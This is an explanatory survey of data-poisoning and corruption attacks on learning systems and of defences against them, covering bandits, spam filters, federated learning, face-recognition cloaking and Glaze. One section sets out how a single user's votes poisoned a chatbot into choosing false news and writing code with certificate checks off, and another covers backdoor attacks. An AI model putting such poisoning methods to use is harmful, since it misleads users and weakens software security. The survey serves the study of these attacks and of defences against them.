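### Learners that allow for corruption

Liu and Shroff concluded that no efficient bandit learner can withstand their attack. Their conclusion holds for learners whose losses grow only with log T, but a learner can gain protection by accepting higher losses.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a robust learner that starts with a list of all the options and tries each of them equally often. After N tries of each, a disruptor with a total budget of C can have shifted any option's average by at most C/N. The learner therefore drops an option only when its average is behind the leader's by more than

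2 × (margin for chance + C/N)

Early on, C/N is large and the learner drops no options. As N grows, the disruptor's largest possible effect, C/N, shrinks towards zero, and the learner can detect real differences between the options. With high probability, it never drops the best one.

If the learner knows C, or an upper limit on it, this rule keeps the extra loss to the order of K × C. In the example, with two options and a budget of 830, that is about 1,660, up to constant factors. In a rough calculation for the example, with a margin for chance that suits a variance of 1, the learner tries each option about 24,000 times before it drops the worse one, and loses about 4,800 instead of 199,000. But when nobody attacks, its caution would make it lose about 3,700, while an ordinary UCB learner would lose 140.

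Some loss in proportion to C is unavoidable, because a disruptor can set every reward to zero until the budget runs out, leaving the learner to guess until then (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*). The factor K comes from a different argument in the paper by Wang and colleagues. Suppose one option out of K gives a small reward ε and the others give nothing. The disruptor changes the reward to zero whenever the learner picks that option, and the budget allows this C/ε times. The learner can't rule out any option until it has tried it more often than that. Going through half the options takes (K/2) × (C/ε) rounds, and the learner loses ε in each, so the total loss is KC/2.

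A learner that doesn't know C is much worse off. If it guards against 500 and the disruptor uses 830, its guarantee no longer holds. Wang and colleagues propose a learner that works in phases, each twice as long as the last, and assumes a smaller budget in each phase. It may drop the best option in a late phase, but by then it has removed the really bad ones, so the remaining options are not much worse. The guaranteed limit on its loss contains a term of the order of K × C², which is about 1.4 million in the example. The guarantee is no use here because the learner could lose at most 200,000 anyway.

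Better design can't remove this problem entirely. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if a learner is guaranteed to lose no more than R when nobody interferes, there are problems in which a disruptor with a budget of 2R can make it lose an amount proportional to T. An efficient learner seldom tries the option that looks worse, so the disruptor needs to falsify only a few observations. The researchers suggest that a learner might tolerate more corruption if its operator accepted worse results when nobody interferes, but they leave this to later work.

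In simulations, robust learners lost less than unprotected ones, though the size of the benefit varied. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) gave a disruptor a budget of 200 over 10,000 rounds, and the losses of unprotected learners grew much faster than those of a robust one. The difference was smaller in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), where the learner must earn rewards with limited resources. The disruptor interfered in 1,200 of 40,000 rounds and spent 240 in total. When it corrupted the reward records, the robust learner's relative loss was 0.416% and the unprotected learner's was 0.617%. When it spent the same 240 on corrupting the records of resources used by each action, the losses were 0.907% and 1.086%, so the choice of records affected losses more than the learner's robustness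 did.

### Corrupting before or after the choice

In all the attacks above that change rewards during learning, the disruptor sees the learner's choice before changing the reward. Much of the earlier work on robust learners assumes the disruptor has to decide the changes for every option before the learner chooses.

A disruptor who sees the learner's choice before changing the reward can do far less corruption. In the example, this disruptor changes the reward only the 2,760 times the learner tries the better option, for a total change of 830. A disruptor who has to commit in advance doesn't know when the learner will try that option, so they must reduce its reward in all million rounds, for a total change of 300,000.

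A learner can defend itself by choosing partly at random, so that a disruptor who acts before the choice can't predict which changes will count. Such learners keep the extra loss roughly proportional to C, even if they don't know C. Wang and colleagues explain that the defence fails against a disruptor who acts after the choice, because that disruptor already knows what the learner chose.

Randomising can even make a learner easier to disrupt. Some learners built for changing rewards divide an option's reward by the probability of picking it, to correct for how rarely they pick it. If that probability is 1%, a change of 1 in the reward shifts the estimate by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out that a disruptor who sees the choice can do nothing in most rounds and use the whole budget on the rare picks.

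Someone rating a recommendation is in the stronger position in this respect because they see what the system chose before they respond, while someone who plants fake reviews before the system recommends anything has to commit without seeing its choice. Unlike the disruptor in these models, the rater controls only their own response.

### Spoiling a spy's model of a motor

The bandit results rest mostly on proofs and simple simulations. Fernandes and colleagues studied an eavesdropper that records the signals of an industrial decoy, and compared directed perturbations with random noise of the same strength.

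The eavesdropper wants to learn how a motor responds to its controller. An attacker with an accurate model could later interfere with the motor and hide the effects, so a less accurate model would make the interference easier to notice. The simulated motor switches at random between standing still and turning at 1 radian per second. The eavesdropper has ten one-minute recordings, with 50 measurements a second, and uses them to train a neural network that predicts the motor's speed from the controller's current signal and the last few speeds.

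The defender can't see the eavesdropper's network and so trains 30 substitutes, or surrogate models, on the same data from different random starting points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. For each measurement in the two seconds after a switch, work out how a small change in it would affect each surrogate's prediction error. This sensitivity is the gradient.
2. Average the gradients over the 30 surrogates, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one network.
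3. Scale the averaged pattern so that its largest value equals a chosen limit.
4. Keep only the largest values, either the top 25%, the top 50% or all of them, and add them to the recorded speeds.

The two seconds after a switch matter most because the signals contain the most information about the motor then, and little when the speed is steady.

Fernandes and colleagues tested 12 conditions, combining four limits on the size of the changes with three shares of measurements to alter. In each condition, they compared the designed pattern with two kinds of random noise of equal power: Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, and a signal that jumps unpredictably between two values. They trained 30 new networks on the altered data, tested them on clean data and recorded each network's largest error.

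| Eavesdropper's method | Largest error compared with Gaussian noise | Largest error compared with two-valued noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.14 times | 2.42 times |
| N4SID | 9.08 times | 8.52 times |

The figures are medians over the 12 conditions. For the networks, the advantage generally grew with the size of the perturbation, and changing only a quarter of the measurements after each switch worked almost as well as changing all of them.

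N4SID is a classical method that fits a linear model to the signals. The defender had not designed the pattern for it, so the result suggests that the perturbation exploits something in the data, not just a weakness of neural networks. Despite the ratio of 9.08, N4SID's errors were generally smaller than the networks'. The ratio is large because its errors under random noise were very small. This may be because the simulated motor is linear and Fernandes and colleagues had set N4SID to fit a model of the right size.

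The results omit eight networks because their errors were enormous. Three of these had trained on Gaussian noise, five on two-valued noise and none on the designed pattern. Leaving them out makes random noise look milder than it was. The effect on the medians is limited, since the eight can have come from at most three of the 12 Gaussian comparisons and at most five of the 12 two-valued ones. But a defender who would be happy for the learner to fail completely once in a while might reasonably count these networks in favour of random noise.

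The set-up also favours the defender. The surrogates and the eavesdropper's networks had the same architecture, took their inputs in the same order and were trained the same way. The only other method tested, N4SID, was run on the same simulated motor. Nobody has yet shown that the pattern works on a real machine, or that an attacker with the spoiled model would be easier to catch.

### Why a consistent push is easier to find

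The designed pattern is almost the same after every switch-on, and almost the mirror image of that after every switch-off. Unlike random noise, it doesn't cancel out over many switches, and a learner can mistake it for part of the motor's behaviour.

Fernandes and colleagues point out that the same consistency could reveal the pattern. An eavesdropper can align the recordings at the moment of each switch and average them. Averaging over 100 switches cuts random measurement noise to a tenth of its size but leaves the pattern at full size. To recognise the pattern as false, the eavesdropper would still need some idea of how a motor should respond. Fernandes and colleagues think a rough prior model could be enough to expose a crude deception, so they keep the changes small. They suggest varying the pattern from switch to switch, but the more it varies, the more of it will average out.

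With bandits, consistency can help the disruptor avoid detection. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a test of whether all the rewards from one option could have come from the same source. At every point, the learner calculates the option's average so far, with a margin for chance around it. It raises an alarm if the resulting ranges have no value in common. In simulations, this test usually detected the attack by Jun and colleagues, because that attack forces an option's average down as learning goes on.

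A constant subtraction that starts with the first try goes undetected, because the rewards look as if they had always come from a slightly worse option. The subtraction of 0.3 in the worked example would go unnoticed if applied this way. Wang, Wang and Wang built a stealthy attack on this principle, but it doesn't always work. If the first option the learner tries happens to give a far higher reward on that try than the target gives on average, the disruptor can't lower that option's rewards to the target's level without setting off the alarm.

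The bandit test compares an option with its own past, so it misses a distortion that was there from the start. An eavesdropper who knows something about motors can instead compare the data with that knowledge, and repetition then makes the distortion easier to see.

A defender can also get outside knowledge from an earlier, clean version of the learner. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) studied simulated robots that plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the effects of their actions. The operator trains the model on a million clean records and later updates it with 5,000 new ones, of which the disruptor can alter 10%. The disruptor first searches for a world model that is close to the truth but leads to bad plans, then alters records to push the training toward that model. For this second step, Hu and colleagues match only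 the direction of the push and ignore its strength, which varies with details such as training batch size.

In 10 of 12 tasks, the directed perturbation lowered the robot's score more than a random one that altered the same share of records. In a task where a simulated dog has to run, the score fell from 637 to 478 with the directed perturbation and to 607 with the random one. Several of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and in two tasks the random perturbation lowered the score more.

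Hu and colleagues then tried to catch the altered data with a detector that compares new records with the clean model's predictions. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the detector caught 40% of the data altered by an aggressive version of the attack and raised false alarms on 6% of the clean data. When the disruptor gave more weight to hiding, the detector caught only 8% of the altered data and overall did barely better than chance. But this stealthier directed attack lowered the robot's score by only 8%, while the random version lowered it by 17%, so on this task, at least, the disruptor lost the advantage of direction by hiding.

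These attacks also assumed that the disruptor knew the victim's architecture, its starting weights and how the operator would train it. That is realistic for models whose weights are public. Hu and colleagues tested a disruptor who lacked the exact weights and didn't know the robot's task, but they regard this only as a first step towards dropping the assumption.

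## How much of the feedback a disruptor has to control

Ordinary users control less of the feedback than the disruptor does in most of the bandit attacks. They control only their own clicks, ratings and votes, and the system also learns from everyone else's honest ones.

### The share of all feedback

Suppose a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and honest users always vote correctly. Their votes have a signal index J of 1, because they reward every good answer and no bad one. Now suppose a share q of the votes comes from people who toss a coin, whose J is 0. The J of all the votes together is the weighted average:

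J = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

Even when 90% of the people rating answers vote by coin toss, J is 0.1 and the chatbot still learns in the right direction, though slowly. People who upvote everything do the same damage, because they don't separate good answers from bad ones either.

People who always vote the opposite of the truth have a J of −1, which gives

J = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

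This reaches 0 when q is 50%. To make the chatbot learn backwards, disruptors need more than half of all the votes.

Honest voters make mistakes, which lowers the threshold. If the honest votes have a J of h, the total J is (1 − q)h − q, which falls to 0 when q = h/(1 + h).

| J of the honest votes | Share of votes that cancels them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 16.7% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% |

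The figures in the table are for disruptors who can always tell good answers from bad ones. Disruptors who judge only as well as the honest voters, and then vote against their own judgment, have a J of −h, so they again need half the votes.

Disruptors' influence depends on the share of votes they cast, which can be much larger than their share of users. If 1% of users vote 50 times as often as everyone else, they cast about a third of the votes. An operator can prevent this by capping the number of votes it counts from each account, so that disruptors have to find more accounts.

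### The share of one item's feedback

These figures make disruption look harder than it is, because most systems learn many separate things, each from only part of their feedback. A review site scores each restaurant from its own ratings. If 20 honest visitors rate a restaurant as good, 21 false ratings can outweigh theirs. On a site with 10 million ratings, those 21 are about 0.0002% of the total, and every other restaurant's score stays the same.

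The operator can give less weight to accounts with no history. If a new account counts a tenth as much as an established one, the disruptor needs more than 200 new accounts to outvote 20 established customers. But this also reduces the influence of honest newcomers, and a patient disruptor can get around it by first building a history of honest ratings elsewhere.

### A hundred emails against a spam filter

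In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gave each word a score based on the share of spam, s, and the share of good mail, g, that contained it:

raw score = s / (s + g)

A score near 1 meant the word was typical of spam. The filter judged a new message by combining the scores of its most informative words.

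The attackers sent emails containing most of a dictionary. The emails were junk, so the filter learned from them as spam and raised the spam score of every word in them. The attack works on rarer words, for which the attack emails outweigh the evidence from the other emails. For example, a word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 good emails and 10 of 5,000 spam emails has a raw score of 0.17. After 101 attack emails, it has occurred in 111 of 5,101 spam emails and its score is 0.69. A common word that occurs in 2,000 good emails and 1,500 spam emails moves only from 0.43 to 0.44.

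Adding 101 emails to a training set of 10,000 was enough to make a spam filter misclassify 36% of good mail. The attackers had filled these emails with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Nelson and colleagues concluded that most users would be better off without the filter.

They also admit that "1% of the messages" understates the attack, because the attackers' emails were very long. Their figures imply that these 101 emails contained about three times as many words as the other 10,000 together, or about three-quarters of the total.

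A second attack targeted a single future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attackers guessed some of its words and put them in 300 junk emails, which were added to a training set of 5,000 ordinary messages. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the 20 emails they targeted.

As a defence, Nelson and colleagues tested each new message before training on it. They trained a small filter with and without the message, and rejected the message if it made the filter much worse at sorting known mail. In a small trial, this test caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the emails from the second attack, because those emails harmed the sorting of only one message, which had not arrived yet.

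### One user and two vote buttons

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether one ordinary user could change what a chatbot tells everyone else, using only prompts and up or down votes. The user can vote only on what the model writes, and the model doesn't normally write the falsehood the user wants to spread.

The user therefore asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, either that a "wag" (an invented animal) lives in the African jungle or that no such species is known. The user upvotes the first sentence and downvotes the second. Adding "What is a Wag?" to the end of the prompt ties the votes to a question that other people might ask.

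The coin flip is there so that the model gives the false sentence only some of the time. The user can't upvote the sentence unless it appears, and if it always appeared, training would have little left to reinforce. GPT-5 gave the false sentence 43% of the time, so collecting 100 upvotes would take about 230 prompts.

Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 feedback records, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The main training method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. They tested the model without the coin-flip prompt.

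| What the votes planted | Chosen in multiple-choice questions | Given in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | No, the model kept its old answer |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No, the model kept its old answer |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The false news included a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index. The insecure code switched off the check that a program is connected to the genuine website. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

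For the false news, about 100 poisoned votes had a statistically significant effect. When 10,000 ordinary votes were added, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the poisoned votes all favour the same answer to the same question, while the ordinary votes are about other things and so don't counteract them. This resembles the restaurant case, because the disruptor cast 1% of all the votes but nearly all the votes on that headline. Similarly, about 250 poisoned training documents can be enough to disrupt a model, whatever its size.

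The main weakness in the evidence is the results for open answers, because people usually ask a chatbot a question without offering it two answers to choose from. For the animal and the news, the attack had no effect on open answers even with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The code attack probably worked better because the model could already write the code both ways, so the attack only had to change how often it used each.

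Under DPO, another common training method, the effect was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. This is far weaker than the effect under KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

Hillel and colleagues trained open models with 7 billion parameters on feedback logs they had put together themselves, and did not poison a commercial chatbot. They used GPT-5 only to check that the coin-flip prompt works. Their simulated crowd included no honest users who downvoted claims about wags.

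A company could cap the votes it uses from each account, but with a cap of ten, an attacker would need only ten accounts to get 100 votes counted. It would probably do better to discard votes on prompts that dictate the answer, since such votes contain little information about which answer is better. Running a general test before releasing the update would not help, because the poisoned model passes. The company could return to an earlier version once it noticed the problem, but it would lose what the model had since learned from honest votes.

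### Letting users choose between whole models

An operator can also give each vote less influence. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which the operator makes two versions of a model, asks s users which they prefer, keeps the winner, and repeats this for b rounds. The training never uses anyone's prompts or the model's replies to them, so a user cannot plant a particular sentence in the model.

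If a disruptor can change m votes in each round, the probability that the operator ends up with a different model is at most

b × (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

The square root in the formula reflects chance variation in the votes. When 10,000 users have no overall preference, the winning version typically gets about 50 votes more than half, so ten false votes change the result only in an unusually close round. By the formula, the risk of this in one round is at most 8.4%. With a million users, that limit falls to 0.84%, and the disruptor would need about 100 false votes to raise it back to 8.4%.

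So with a hundred times as many users, a disruptor needs about ten times as many false votes. As a share of the user base, that is a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% in this case. This applies to close contests. If a million users split 52% to 48%, the disruptor has to change 20,000 votes just to force a tie.

Labiad and colleagues state the bound for a fully informed disruptor, but it seems to fit only one who backs the same version from the start. When users are evenly split, a disruptor who sees the count and can push either way is about twice as likely to succeed as one who always backs the same version, though this does not change the square root in the bound.

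The guarantee also weakens with every round. With a million users, ten false votes and 100 rounds, the bound is 84%, which offers little assurance. The operator learns only which of two models won each round, so the method extracts very little information from many votes. In experiments, a few hundred evaluations did improve language models on maths problems, but the resistance to poisoning is a mathematical result about an idealised vote.

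### Users who act together

People also coordinate changes to their data to get better treatment from a platform. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) examines how large such a group has to be. In its main example, a freelancing platform trains a model to tag résumés with skills. Group members put an inconspicuous mark in their résumés and attach the tag they want, hoping the model will learn to give that tag to any résumé with the mark.

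Let α be the group's share of all résumés and ξ the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark. The group has to outvote only the outsiders who happen to use the same mark. In the worst case, none of those outsiders has the desired tag. For a model that fits the data perfectly, the success rate is then at least

1 − ξ × (1 − α) / α

To guarantee 90% success, the group has to control a share α = ξ/(0.1 + ξ) of all résumés, where ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that contain the mark. The group needs about 9% of all résumés if one ordinary résumé in 100 contains the mark, and 0.1% if one in 10,000 does.

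Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés in more than 2,000 training runs. Fewer than 100 altered résumés produced near-perfect success. Members who could change only their text, not their tags, needed a few hundred. The group also needed fewer members when the researchers randomised the tags on some of the other résumés. Random noise alone may only slow a learner down, but here it helped the group's directed push by weakening the evidence against it.

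Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who each add a new song to one playlist so that a streaming service will recommend it. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on a public set of a million Spotify playlists, in which nearly half the tracks occur only once. The best strategy for a small group was to put the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist, because that placement may be the model's only example of what follows the rare song.

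Fans with as few as 60 playlists could get a song recommended up to 25 times as often as expected from its share of the training playlists. With about 200 playlists (0.02% of the total), they got it recommended 23 times as often on average. Putting the song at a random or fixed position in each playlist achieved nothing. The fans need to know which songs are rare, but play counts scraped from Spotify were a good substitute for the full data.

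The effect was small in absolute terms. The group with 200 playlists got its song recommended for about one playlist in 220, and other recommendations hardly changed. That may be a success for the fans, but the method would be useless for ruining the recommender.

Groups can also interfere with each other, so many disruptors with different aims may achieve less than fewer who agree. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested a language classifier and a recommender, and found that a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group was active. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) worked out how the result depends on the groups' sizes and on how far their goals agree. Their later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with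 Multiple Collectives* (2026), gives bounds that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

An operator can train a model with differential privacy, which formally limits how much one person's data can change the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action against models trained this way. The guarantee covers one person at a time and weakens as more people coordinate.

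### A shared model trained on millions of phones

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server picks some of the devices. Each trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server then averages the updates.

A disruptor can feed false data to a device or, after breaking into it, write the update directly. The second method is much stronger because, if the server takes a plain average of the updates, one device can wreck the model in a single round by sending a very large one.

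Earlier research on general sabotage of this kind usually assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that 25% of the installations of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, would be 250 million devices. They consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for false data and 0.01% for false updates. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at their estimate of $25 each.

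They then attacked servers that take a plain average. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Task | No attack | False data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That is fair for false data, but losses of 9 or 10 points from false updates are not small, though another passage in their paper gives the loss on handwriting as about 2 points. They recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that did well early and was ruined later would still score highly. Best accuracy is the right measure only for an operator that saves earlier versions and can roll back to the best one.

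Capping each device's influence works much better. The server sets a maximum size for updates and shrinks any that exceed it. In a round with 1,000 devices, one device can then move the average by at most a thousandth of that maximum. With this cap, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each device may use was also highly effective against false data.

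*XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 devices, with 1% taking part in each round, and found that the damage grew with the share of malicious devices until the model was nearly unusable. It tested shares from 1% to 30%, and even 1% is 10 to 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could manage. The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to control a device. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out mass fake accounts. If fake participants are easy to add, the larger shares become plausible.

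Random selection also makes it harder for malicious devices to act together. If the server picks 10 devices out of 100, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* to argue that many published attacks depend on unrealistic assumptions about participation.

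Researchers tested attacks that plant a hidden backdoor, with 1% to 10% of devices malicious and no special defence. The devices differed in their data, speed and connection, as real ones do. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. On one set of tabular data, one attack succeeded consistently while three others were much weaker. On another, an attack worked at one particular share of malicious devices but also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which would have exposed it. Adding more malicious devices did not reliably make the attacks more effective.

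### Spoiling a corner or degrading the whole

Disruptors need the least false feedback to corrupt the parts of a system that receive little honest feedback. Where feedback comes from use, these are also the parts that few people use. Suppose the least-reviewed half of the restaurants on the review site have 2% of its 10 million ratings. Slightly more than 200,000 well-placed false ratings could reverse the verdict on all of those restaurants. But if ratings are proportional to visits, only about 2% of diners would be affected. To mislead most diners, the disruptor also has to outnumber the honest reviewers of popular restaurants, which brings the false ratings needed back towards half of all feedback.

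A case that gets little feedback can still matter a great deal to someone, such as the company that never sees a rival's bid. It can also affect many people, who may run code that a chatbot writes even though few of them vote on whether it checks a website's identity.

General damage lowers the system's overall accuracy, so the operator is also more likely to notice it, and can then stop the updates and go back to an earlier version. A false answer to one question barely changes that accuracy, so it can remain until somebody asks the question and recognises the answer as false.

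## Why perturbed data often stops protecting once the learner adapts

Several tools let people make small, barely noticeable changes to their own pictures that mislead a learner trained on them without permission. These changes are often effective against the learners the tools were designed for, but much less effective once an operator adapts.

Fawkes, released in 2020, is a defence against face recognition. A face recognition company scrapes labelled photos from the web, and a neural network called a feature extractor turns each photo into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar faces. To identify someone on a security camera, the company looks for the stored photo whose numbers are closest to those of the camera image. Fawkes alters users' photos before they post them, so that the extractor gives these photos numbers far from those of the user's real face. An unaltered camera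 image of the user then matches someone else.

Fawkes calculates its changes on surrogate models because the extractor a company will use is not known in advance. Users have to hope that these changes also mislead other models.

### The advantage of moving second

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that such tools cannot protect anyone for long. Their argument has four steps:

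1. A user alters a photo once, before posting it. After someone has copied it, the user can't improve the alteration.
2. The operator keeps the copy and can apply any method that becomes available later.
3. The photo stays useful for years, because faces change slowly. A system can recognise someone at 30 from photos taken at 20.
4. The alteration therefore has to mislead every method the operator might try in those years, including methods nobody has invented yet. The operator needs only one that works.

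Better alteration tools don't protect old photos. Suppose users improve their alterations every year, and in year five the operator finds a method that defeats everything from years one to four. The operator can then train on the photos from those four years and ignore newer ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that there is an arms race, because a new alteration protects only new photos and the old ones are enough to recognise the user.

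Evasion reverses the order of moves. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a camera can study the system first, while the operator must commit to a model before seeing the glasses.

The operator can also adapt more easily than users can. Anyone can download Fawkes, so the operator can see what it does to a photo, but users never see the operator's model and can't tell whether their alterations worked.

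### The argument tested on faces

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on about 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities, they altered all of that person's photos in the operator's collection, then tried to recognise the person in unaltered photos. An extractor called WebFace got 55% to 77% of the photos wrong, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people whose photos in the collection were unaltered.

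To simulate an operator who adapts, they then ran the tools on photos of half the celebrities and trained WebFace to give each person's altered and unaltered photos the same name. After this training, the error rate was no higher for people who had altered their photos than for anyone else.

The evidence that simply waiting for newer models defeats these alterations is weaker than it looks. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against MagFace, an extractor from March 2021. But it also failed against older extractors, and seriously affected only WebFace, which its makers had used as a surrogate. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, also failed against MagFace, which already existed by then. LowKey, from January 2021, worked against the newer MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, an OpenAI image model from the same month, that the researchers had adapted to faces. These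 results show that an alteration often fails against a model its makers didn't target, which is bad enough for users, but they don't show much about the effect of time.

A separate test by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gives more direct evidence of how well alterations work over time. They altered ordinary pictures to fool four leading image classifiers of 2015. The alterations also fooled other classifiers from that period but hardly affected much later ones. The test involved evasion rather than poisoning, but both depend on alterations working on models they weren't designed for.

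### What the operator has to have and know

The second step of the argument holds only if the operator keeps copies, and some don't. An operator that works from a list of links has to download the pictures again for each new model, and gets whatever is online at the time. A user who replaces old pictures with better-protected ones would then gain some protection, unless a web archive still has the old versions.

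Most users also have unaltered pictures online from before these tools existed, and the operator could train on those alone. In Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests, a single unaltered photo among many altered ones greatly weakened the protection. Mixing alterations from two versions of Fawkes also weakened it. The extractor that the updated version targeted had a 100% error rate when all of a user's photos carried that version's alterations, and a 6% error rate when half carried the original version's instead.

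An operator can wait for better models without knowing that any photos have been altered. Filtering or repairing altered photos requires finding them first, which turned out to be easy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered.

In a real collection, however, altered photos are rare. If 1,000 photos in a million were altered and the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones (the rate those figures imply if the test used equal numbers of altered and clean photos), it would flag 998 altered photos and about 2,000 clean ones. That makes it a poor way to find out who uses Fawkes, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues feared the police might do. It would still work well for cleaning a dataset, because the operator would lose only one clean photo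 in 500.

### Data that teaches a shortcut

Other tools try to make a whole collection of pictures useless for training. The altered pictures, known as unlearnable examples, give a model a shortcut. If every picture of a horse contains the same faint pattern, a model can learn to spot the pattern, which is easier than learning what a horse looks like. It then fails on ordinary pictures of horses.

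*Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) tests CUDA, a protection method that blurs each class of pictures in its own way, so that all horses have one kind of blur and all ships another. Kim and Sandoval-Segura trained a model on a CUDA-blurred version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, then asked it to classify new pictures that they had also blurred. The model had learned to recognise the blurs. It was right 93% of the time when the blur matched the picture's class and 6% of the time when the blur belonged to another class.

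Another method, error-minimising noise, finds the shortcut by calculation. For pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the owner looks for small changes δᵢ that solve

min over δ, min over θ, of Σ L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

where θ stands for the settings of a surrogate model and L measures its error. In practice the owner trains the surrogate for a while, adjusts the changes to lower its error further, and repeats. A model learns from its errors, so pictures on which it makes almost none teach it almost nothing. Pushing the error up instead can work even better. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes changes that make a surrogate mistake one class for another. In a test on faces, a model trained on the altered pictures recognised the protected people only 8% of the time, half as often as with error-minimising noise.

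Simple changes to the pictures can remove a shortcut. A model trained on the blurred CIFAR-10 pictures reached an accuracy of 23%, compared with 94% for clean pictures. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened each picture by a random amount and removed its finest detail, accuracy rose to 79%. Either step alone left accuracy below 40%. On larger photographs in 100 classes, the same treatment raised accuracy only from 3% to 43%, compared with 82% for clean pictures, so the blur still did considerable damage.

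Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, search for the right treatment automatically. They train a model on the protected pictures until it relies on the shortcut, then look for combinations of up to 18 ordinary edits, such as shearing and blurring, that make this model fail while leaving the picture recognisable. If the model fails on an edited picture, the edit has probably destroyed the shortcut. Against error-minimising noise, the method restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 80%. But on two protections it had not been tuned for, it did worse than choosing the edits at random, so knowing which protection the owner used still matters.

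An operator with the protection tool and a few unprotected pictures can do much better. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where these pictures are of the same kind as the protected ones, perhaps from before the owner started using the tool. The operator runs them through the tool to get before-and-after pairs, then trains a generative model on the pairs to recover the original from the protected version. The model can then clean protected pictures that were not in the training pairs.

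| Pictures | Accuracy with no protection | Protected | Cleaned using 500 pairs | Cleaned using 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine methods | 94.0% | 9.5–23.8% | 84.3–94.1% | 92.9–93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, nine methods | 74.3% | 1.5–36.1% | 62.8–74.2% | 71.0–74.6% |
| Faces, three methods | 87.8% | 1.7–3.2% | 82.5–87.8% | 87.5–87.6% |

The table gives the range across the protection methods. Wang and colleagues tried two or four settings each time and reported the best, which slightly inflates the figures, but the gaps they closed are far larger than any such inflation.

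### Glaze and the forger

A forger can download about 20 works by an artist, fine-tune an image generator on them, and produce new pictures in that artist's style. In 2023, the fine-tuning took about 18 minutes on an old consumer graphics card.

Glaze is a free tool that alters artworks to prevent this. In image generators such as Stable Diffusion, an encoder first compresses each picture into a list of features, and the generator learns to connect these features with words. Glaze picks a style unlike the artist's own and calculates small changes that move the picture's features towards that style. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but a generator trained on it learns the wrong style.

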